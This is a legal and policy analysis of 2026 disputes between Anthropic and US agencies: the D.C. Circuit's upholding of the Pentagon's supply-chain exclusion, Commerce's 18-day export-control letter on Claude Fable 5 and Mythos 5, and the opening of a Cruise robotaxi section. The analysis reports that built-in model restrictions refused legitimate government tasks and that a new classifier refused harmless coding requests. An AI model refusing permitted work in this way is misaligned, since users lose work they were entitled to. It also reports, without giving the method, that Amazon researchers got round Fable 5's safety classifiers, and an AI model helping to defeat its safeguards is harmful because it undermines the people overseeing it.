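The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. But they treated that harm as purely financial. They reasoned that a prior hearing would have been valuable to the company only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that the exclusion was deterring it from speaking. They also doubted the size of the loss, because Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told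 his staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store.

The judges weighed this against the military's interest. They wrote that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical AI services during an active conflict. The department depended on Anthropic for regular updates, the two sides had recently disagreed about what the existing policy allowed in military operations, and Amodei had called some of the department's statements "just straight up lies". The judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with "judicial management" of wartime procurement.

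That contrast probably overstates what a stay would have done. Thirteen days earlier, Lin had blocked the other designation but left the department free to drop Claude by ordinary means, and a stay in Washington could have been limited in the same way. The department also planned to keep using Claude for months. The government had a better point about subcontractors, because without § 4713 the department would have had more trouble keeping Claude out of the work they did for it.

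The judges did agree to expedite the case and set oral argument for 19 May. They told both sides to answer three questions: whether the court had jurisdiction yet, whether the department had actually taken or directed any specific procurement action, and whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. The third question is technical, and the judges had only the parties to answer it.

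### Why the majority upheld the exclusion

At the argument, Katsas was more concerned with later versions of Claude than with the one already installed. "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," he told Anthropic's lawyer, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that he and Rao also suggested that unpredictable technology and a lack of trust in its supplier might be enough to justify exclusion.

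On 25 September the court denied Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the court's opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented.

The majority first decided what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that the definition required ill intent because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Katsas rejected this based on the text, reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which implies a bad motive or secrecy. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes him as writing that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

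On that reading the government needed much less evidence. It had to show only that Anthropic might control what Claude would do for the military, not that the company might betray the military. Anthropic's own executives had more or less said so. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had described training Claude on a "constitution", a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm, and Amodei had written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. After the argument over a military operation overseas, the department was unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". Katsas concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk.

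The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are weak support for the argument about the battlefield, because the two limits in dispute were contract terms, and a contract term cannot make a model refuse an order. The refusals do show that a safeguard can block legitimate work by accident, but buyers can learn a good deal about that risk by testing the model on their own tasks.

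The majority accepted Hegseth's use of the urgent route. It also rejected the due process claim, because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them through an administrative appeal. Anthropic asked the department to reconsider, and by 4 June it had received a decision that left the exclusion in place. Anthropic then filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

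The urgency is hard to reconcile with the timetable. Hegseth signed the designation a week after threatening Amodei with it in person, and the department could have used that week to send Anthropic its evidence and ask for a written answer. In the department's defence, Anthropic knew from the meeting what was coming and why, and it used the time to say publicly that it would not change its mind. A formal notice might not have changed the outcome of the negotiation.

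The majority rejected the free speech claim on the facts. It held that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

### Henderson's dissent and the trade association's objection

At the argument in May, Henderson said, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

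Her dissent is about the statutory definition. Using the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the legislative history, she concluded that Congress was aiming at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic, which had argued openly over two clauses, did not fit. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has this backwards in its case summary, where Henderson argues that Anthropic did fall within the definition.)

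She also argued that the word "risk" adds nothing under the majority's reading. If "manipulate" only means control, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department thinks unreasonable is certain to manipulate its product, because it has already announced what it will do.

Both readings have some support in the text. "Maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the others. On the other hand, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a statute about supply chain security. A software firm that disables a feature until the customer pays for it has declined to allow a use, but few people would call that firm a supply chain risk. The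 majority's reading is still possible, and the phrase "any person" makes it much easier to support than it would be under § 3252.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has taken up Henderson's warning. Burke Kappler, of its litigation centre, argues that the ruling turns a safeguard against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for federal buyers. A supplier with open, ordinary licence terms can now be put in the same category as a saboteur, and he expects technology firms to become warier of defence work. CCIA is not a neutral observer, since it joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the case.

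The objection is right about the definition. Most commercial software comes with terms that limit its use, so after this decision very few suppliers fall outside the definition. An agency must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. That requirement is now the supplier's main legal protection, but courts defer most to agencies on findings of this kind.

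### The two courts side by side

| | San Francisco (Lin) | Washington (Katsas and Rao) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | An "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system, which Lin read as covert acts | "Any person" who manipulates a product, which includes openly controlling its use |
| Bad motive | Needed, and not shown | Not needed |
| Record | "Slim", with no explanation of how Anthropic could interfere | "Ample support" for a risk that Claude would not perform as needed |
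| Deference | Owed, but no articulable basis to defer to | "More deference" on assessments of national security |
| Hearing | Required beforehand, because the government had shown no urgency | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Speech | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department acted on a refused contract term |
| Orders under review | The § 3252 designation, the President's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion from the department's own supply chain |
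| Remedy | Designation cancelled and enforcement permanently barred | None, since the court denied the petitions |

The statutes' wording accounts for quite a lot of the split, though Bloomberg Government points out that President Trump appointed both Katsas and Rao. Lin relied on the word "adversary", which § 4713 lacks. The difference in definition also explains most of the disagreement over the evidence. Both courts were looking at largely the same memorandum by Michael, which contains almost nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage the military and a fair amount to suggest that it would limit what Claude does. A judge could consistently find the memorandum slim evidence of the first and ample evidence of the second. Henderson's dissent shows that the wording did not determine the result, since she read "any person" and still required deception.

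The scope of the orders also explains part of why the two courts differed. The exclusion reviewed in Washington applied only to the department and to work that contractors did for it. A contractor could still use Claude for its other customers, as the judges noted in April. Lin was also reviewing a presidential directive that covered every agency and a ban on contractors that the government admitted was unlawful. Measures that reach that far beyond the problem look more like punishment than the narrower order in Washington did.

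Neither explanation covers the constitutional claims very well, because both courts considered the same due process clause, the same First Amendment, and the same events of late February and early March. Lin saw no urgency, given six months of continued use, while the Washington majority saw a military decision that needed only a prompt explanation afterwards. On speech, Lin gave weight to officials' complaints about Anthropic's rhetoric, and the majority to the ultimatum, which was about a contract clause. The evidence could support either inference, and the choice depends largely on how much a judge trusts an official who invokes national security.

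Both statutes also require a finding that no less intrusive measure would work. Lin faulted the department for not discussing milder measures, whereas the Washington majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Clearinghouse. Yet under either law, the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. After the May argument, *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog *Notice & Comment*, described the government as a customer that picked a rarely used statute over the normal ways of winding down a contract.

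The D.C. Circuit does not always defer to the Pentagon. Garcia (2026), writing for a different panel, partly reversed a judgment upholding the Pentagon's listing of the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company, and sent the case back for further proceedings. DJI had also complained of unfair procedure, thin evidence and poor explanation. *Hesai*, which Lin drew on, came from this court too. Anthropic might have done better in September before a different panel.

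### Going straight to an appeals court

Under § 4713, a supplier has sixty days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the action. Congress uses review provisions like this to get one authoritative answer quickly. The case skips the trial court, the appeals judges work from the agency's record, and agencies don't face conflicting rulings from around the country.

Here the design produced neither a quick decision nor a single answer. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days from petition to decision, against 171 for Lin's final judgment. The reconsideration and the second petition account for some of that time. The judges also asked for extra written arguments twice, and Henderson would have refused the second round. The removal order's 180 days ran out on 2 September, more than three weeks before the ruling. Even if Anthropic had won, the department would by then have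 replaced most of what it was using, though the company could have competed for new work. Lin's judgment could still face a full appeal, whereas the Washington case has already been through one, so the comparison slightly overstates how much faster the San Francisco court was.

The Act covers only actions under § 4713, so Anthropic had to split one dispute between two courts, each of which saw part of the government's conduct. An appeals court also hears no witnesses. Lin did not hold a trial either, but a trial judge can call for testimony when the technical facts are in doubt. The three judges in Washington had asked whether Anthropic could alter its models, but they could only order more briefs.

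The April order left two further questions open. The judges asked whether a court can review a determination before the agency takes a specific procurement action under it. They apparently concluded that they had jurisdiction, since they decided the merits, but another supplier could lose weeks on the same argument. The government also suggested that the Act gives the court no power to grant a stay. The judges did not need to decide that question because they refused a stay on other grounds. If the government is right, an agency head who invokes urgency can exclude a supplier without a prior hearing, and no judge can suspend the exclusion while the case is pending.

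### What is still in force

The § 4713 exclusion has applied continuously since March. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that Michael said in early September, a week after Lin's judgment, that Anthropic was still designated. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the company and the President as "in tune". The department may not buy Claude, and its contractors may not use it on the department's work, though they may use it for other customers. Lin's judgment bars enforcement of the President's directive and the wider ban, although another agency head could in principle start their own § 4713 procedure.

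The panel delayed the effect of its September ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The delay gave Anthropic no relief because the court had never suspended the exclusion.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the ruling stands. The petition also cited the conflict with Lin's decision. This is a weaker ground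 because a trial court in California does not bind the D.C. Circuit and was applying a different statute.

The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they leave out the petitions the full court turned down.

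## The export-control letter that took two Claude models offline for 18 days

In June 2026, while both Pentagon lawsuits awaited a final ruling, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. Its order governed who could use a commercial product rather than what the government buys, and it took effect the evening Anthropic received it. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court decided whether it was lawful.

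### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. According to Perez, these classifiers diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

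Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and provides it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want a shutdown. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either of the two Claude models, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly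 ninety minutes. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The shutdown cut off some users whose access the government presumably wanted to preserve. The UK AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). An order about a safety flaw had therefore interrupted one of the few independent bodies able to study it. More than eighty security leaders signed an open letter calling the shutdown reckless. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, made the same case in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He wrote that Firefox engineers had fixed 271 bugs found by an earlier Mythos model in a single release, though he conceded that most such bugs are not working attacks.

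Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on the Monday and continued to meet them after that. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

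### A grave flaw or a narrow one

Lutnick cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through a third party, according to Reuters, which saw the letter (Freifeld, 2026). He did not explain what those services would do with the models.

Rozenshtein sets out the fuller account that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave in public. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government showed officials how to defeat Fable 5's guardrails. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. He also said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

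In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said that the government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks dangerous abilities across the board. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

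Anthropic's later tests partly support this. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

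These comparisons cover only what was in Amazon's report. An official reading it might have worried less about the vulnerabilities it contained than about what else the technique could get the model to do, since Anthropic itself described the model behind the classifiers as the best in the world at this work. Rerunning a few examples on weaker models does not address that concern. However, nobody in government has published evidence that the technique produced anything more dangerous.

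Krikorian thinks the two accounts of Anthropic's response cannot both be true, but they may be easier to reconcile than he thinks. Anthropic could have heard about the flaw, judged it trivial and declined to withdraw a product over it, and an official who thought the flaw was grave would have called that a refusal. It is still not known how serious the flaw was or exactly what officials told the company before 5:21. A written notice, even one sent that morning, would have settled the second question.

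CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, was the natural body to assess the safeguards. On 30 June Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of a government finding in which it had an interest. Krikorian wrote that the administration had told its testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order. If the summary is right about the original safeguards, the case for a worldwide shutdown is weaker, although safeguards that are generally strong can still have one serious flaw.

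Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. He defended the order before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that officials had evaluated the risks of letting the model spread. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the department, handled that work. His answer doesn't establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter.

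### How the letter worked

The bureau usually controls exports by publishing a rule about an item, a destination or a buyer. An is-informed letter lets it impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule. The requirement binds the company as soon as it receives notice, even if it has broken no law. The bureau has been using these letters more often, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and sent some to the chip designer Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. Just Security notes that the letters often precede broader public restrictions.

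Kessler told the committee that a letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. Commerce can therefore impose a restriction with less review than it needs to grant a licence.

Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences through the department's online portal, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains. But the bureau reviews applications of this type with a presumption of denial. The requirement had no end date and would last until the bureau sent another letter. The 2018 Act behind it has no expiry date either, as Fergusson and Kerr (2021) note in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

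One of the two legal authorities Lutnick cited is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under its jurisdiction when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be used in, or diverted to, military intelligence work for certain countries. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers others, such as Iran and North Korea, through a separate list. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU.

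A Canadian programmer is none of these things, but the wording still gives the government an argument for a worldwide order. The rule covers these organisations "wherever located", and it covers diversion as well as direct use. A GRU officer could buy a subscription through a front company in Lisbon, and Anthropic had no reliable way of spotting him. The bureau might say that every foreigner carries the risk if the company cannot tell which one is the officer.

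By that argument, the bureau could require a licence for selling almost any online service to any foreigner, and the list of countries would have no purpose. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that public reports gave the bureau a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence, but considers a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

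The other authority is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The provision applies only to technology that the government has already identified under the preceding subsection, though the quoted words seem to describe Lutnick's letter. To identify a technology, several departments must draw on public and classified information, consider how far foreign countries have developed it and whether a control would work, and allow a period for public comment.

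Commerce may not have identified any such technology. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process before controlling these models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later testified that the export-control letter had no interagency review, which suggests that the department had not followed the process, unless it can point to an earlier identification that covers AI models. Its lawyers could argue that an "interim" control is meant to be imposed before a long process ends. That is a sensible way to run an emergency power, but the statute applies interim controls to technology "identified", in the past tense. The same section requires the secretary to take account of restricted countries and likely users when he sets the level of control,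 which is hard to reconcile with a single worldwide rule.

### Is using a hosted model an "export"?

Both authorities depend on an export or a transfer. Suppose a programmer in Toronto types a request to Fable 5, and the model, running on a server in the United States, returns a reply. Commerce has to explain what Anthropic exported.

The model's weights are the easiest thing to treat as controlled technology, but the programmer does not receive them because they never leave Anthropic's servers. Export law's "deemed export" rule treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This rule could still cover Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that the order might then bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

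For ordinary users, Commerce's best argument is that the model's answers can themselves be exports of controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled. An answer containing working attack code is that kind of information, and it crosses the border. An American engineer who emailed the same code to a foreign client would clearly have exported something, and it would be odd for the law to treat the code differently because a model wrote it.

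Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests another argument for Commerce, based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If someone with enough access can extract a model's abilities, giving access starts to resemble transferring the technology.

The opposing argument rests mostly on the bureau's earlier statements. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, the bureau treated remote access to software as not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Its 2016 rule explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. The Harvard essay draws a comparison with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The regulations exclude object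 code from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not count as a release, the possibility of distillation probably should not either.

The argument from outputs also fits the letter badly. Lutnick required a licence for the two models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Mayer Brown adds that he did not identify which controlled items the models were supposed to help anyone build. The licence requirement covered even a law firm in Ottawa using Fable 5 to summarise a contract, which an order against attack code would not have restricted.

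Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January to extend export controls to remote access. They ask why the House saw a need to grant this power if Commerce already had it. The argument is fair but not strong, because legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubts about existing law, and one chamber's vote is not law.

Under the regulations as they stood, the critics have the better case about ordinary users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators saw the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Under *Loper Bright*, a court need not accept the bureau's new position, and three opinions to the contrary would make that position harder to defend. Congress had also given Commerce a power that might have suited a hosted service better. The bureau's military-intelligence rules, *Expansion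 of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), note that the 2018 Act covers Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services, as well as exports. Using that power would have avoided the argument about what crossed the border, though it would have been much harder to apply to every foreigner.

### What review the export statute leaves

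Any challenger would have difficulty getting a judge to hear these arguments. Section 4821 of the 2018 Act says that functions exercised under the Act "shall not be subject to" most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code text lists sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706. Section 553 requires agencies to give public notice of new rules and take comments. Sections 701 to 706 contain the right to sue, the arbitrary-and-capricious test and the court's power to set an order aside. Lin relied on these last provisions when she cancelled the Pentagon's designation, but a company facing an export order cannot use them.

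The exemption is older than the 2018 Act. According to the National Academies, the Act's 1979 predecessor was the only major export control statute to exempt the Commerce Department from this type of review. The exemption is easy to understand when the dispute is about selling a machine tool to a hostile state, because delay may let the shipment leave, the evidence is often secret, and courts know little about foreign armies. Civil penalty proceedings are an exception and require a formal hearing, so a company that is fined for defying an order gets more procedure than one that obeys.

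The regulations do offer an administrative appeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeal from an administrative action* allows anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a bureau action to ask the Under Secretary to reconsider it. Regulations and penalty orders are among the actions that cannot be appealed, but a letter to one company is not obviously either. The appellant has 45 days to file a written statement, and the Under Secretary may allow an informal hearing. Filing does not pause the order unless the Under Secretary agrees to a stay.

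To appeal, Anthropic would have had to ask Under Secretary Kessler to overrule his boss, Lutnick, who had signed the letter. Kessler was unlikely to do that, so talking directly to Lutnick's staff made more sense. The order also lasted less than half the time allowed for filing an appeal.

Part 756, which contains this appeal, also has a section on protecting national security information while a court reviews the bureau's actions. The department evidently expects some cases to reach a judge despite § 4821, and some can. A challenger may still claim that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power Congress gave him. This claim does not depend on the Administrative Procedure Act, but it is much harder to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confined it to cases where an agency has acted entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific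 prohibition in a statute, so an ordinary misreading of the word "export" might not qualify.

Courts can also review constitutional claims, because a statute would have to be very explicit to rule them out. Anthropic had a stronger due process interest than most exporters because its product was already on the market and it lost its American customers as well as its foreign ones. Under *Mathews*, a judge would see a high risk of error in an order that rested on a disputed technical report the company could have answered in a day. The government's claim of urgency was also more believable than in the Pentagon case. Hegseth had allowed six months of continued use, whereas Lutnick acted three days after the release and wanted the models withheld that night. A judge might therefore have let the government act first, as long as it held a hearing later.

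A retaliation claim would have been less certain than the one Anthropic won in San Francisco. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and he quotes Hegseth celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic was treated more harshly, since it received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request, but the Amazon report may explain the difference.

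### The customer who sued

Anthropic never challenged the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. In its complaint, Legion called the harm it was suffering "immediate, irreparable, and existential."

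Lutnick's letter was not addressed to Legion, so the company first had to show standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, and losing that right is a concrete injury. Causation is harder to show for its American staff, because the letter never forbade Anthropic to serve them, and the government could say that Anthropic chose to cut them off. The Canadian developers avoid that problem, because Lutnick had forbidden access by such people unless he licensed it. A court could also remedy the harm, since Anthropic was saying publicly that it wanted to restore access as soon as possible.

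Legion alleged that the government had exceeded the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law. The exemption in § 4821 is an obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. Legion could argue that it covers only functions exercised "under" the 2018 Act, and that an order exceeding the Act is not such a function. The government would answer that a court would then always have to review an order to decide whether it may review it. Courts are somewhat receptive to that answer.

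Lutnick had not invoked sanctions law, but the reference to it matters because of an exemption called the Berman Amendment, which stops the President from using that law to block "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. The Harvard essay treats the exemption as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack. But § 4817 incorporates it by providing that the secretary "may not control under this subsection" any technology described in the part of the sanctions law that contains the exemption.

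This was potentially Legion's most useful point, because it supplies the specific prohibition that an *ultra vires* claim needs. But a model that writes new text on request is not much like a book, even if the text it writes is, and the exemption has exceptions for some national-security controls. The prohibition also binds the secretary only under that subsection, so if a court rejected § 4817 as a basis for the letter, the government could still rely on the military-intelligence rule.

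The broadest argument against the letter relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had recently helped challengers in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, when it held that the sanctions law does not allow the President to impose tariffs, although the statute lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices agreed on the result, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

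The parallel with the June letter is fairly close. In both cases officials found a large new power in general words that nobody had used that way before, and cited national security or an emergency. A power to decide which foreigners may use any American AI service is also economically important. The differences favour the Commerce Department. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, whereas Congress has plainly given the department the job of controlling sensitive exports. The letter also covered only two products of one company. A judge could reasonably see it as a small use of a familiar power or as the first use of an enormous one. Only three justices supported the doctrine in the tariff case, so its force in a security dispute is uncertain.

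### Withdrawn before a ruling

Seven days after Legion filed its complaint, Lutnick withdrew the letter, giving Legion what it had asked for. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models but did not explain what had changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

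Anthropic described two changes. The first was a new classifier, which it had trained with the government's help. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also led to more refusals of harmless coding and debugging requests. The government can fairly cite this as evidence that a fix was available all along. Anthropic can reply that it made its product worse for programmers to block something that weaker models do freely.

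The second was a set of commitments about future models:

- Anthropic will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- It will quickly investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share new safeguards for testing.
- It will dedicate staff and computing power to joint security research.
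- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic presented these commitments partly as an extension of almost two years of cooperation, and it had argued publicly for a government power to block dangerous models. So it may have been willing to agree to much of this anyway. But it made them while its two best models were offline, and no statute required them. Ten days before the letter, the President had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary that system can be after what happened to Fable 5. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler much the same question, and Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who stay outside the voluntary system.

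A judge who reviews an order can also ask whether its conditions are lawful, but nobody could ask that about these commitments because they were not formally conditions of anything. In their letter, the House members had asked for answers by 26 June to twelve questions, including what criteria would govern rescission, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler in July, complained at the session that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

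The withdrawal probably made Legion's case moot. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and once the letter was withdrawn, the court had nothing left to cancel or forbid. Legion could not easily turn the case into a claim for its losses, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages.

Legion could have tried two exceptions. One applies where a defendant stops the challenged conduct voluntarily and might resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end his lawsuit, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't repeat the conduct for the same reasons. Kessler's remark about the "tools at our disposal" would have helped Legion make a similar argument. The other exception is for disputes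 that are too short for a court to finish and likely to recur for the same plaintiff. Eighteen days is certainly short enough. The government would answer both arguments by saying that the letter concerned two named models and one flaw, which Anthropic had since fixed, and that a future order against some other model might never affect Legion.

Even if Anthropic had won on mootness, a lawsuit would have taken months and produced, at best, a declaration about a letter no longer in force. Few companies would pay for that, and Anthropic had good reasons not to sue. It was already fighting one department in two courts, and it needed Commerce's goodwill for its next release. As a result, no judge has ruled on Commerce's reading of "export". Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company whose online service foreigners use, especially one that sells security tools. It suggests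 that the bureau could instead publish a temporary classification listing the technical features of a model that concern it. Developers could then check their models against a public standard, and a company that thought the standard unlawful could challenge a rule that would probably still be in force when the lawsuit ended.

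## Acting first and reviewing within days: driverless cars and aircraft

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was in effect for 18 days, too short a time for an ordinary lawsuit. Some older safety laws address this problem by letting officials act at once and giving the company the right to a hearing soon afterwards. California has such a rule for driverless cars and used it in October 2023 against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. American aviation law has a stricter version, under which a separate agency can decide within days that there is no emergency.

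### Cruise loses its permits

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of an empty driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet.

The next day Cruise briefed several agencies, including the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that Cruise's video ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not mention any further movement, and that the DMV learned of it from another agency. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise employees, however, have said that they played all 45 seconds of it at the first meeting.

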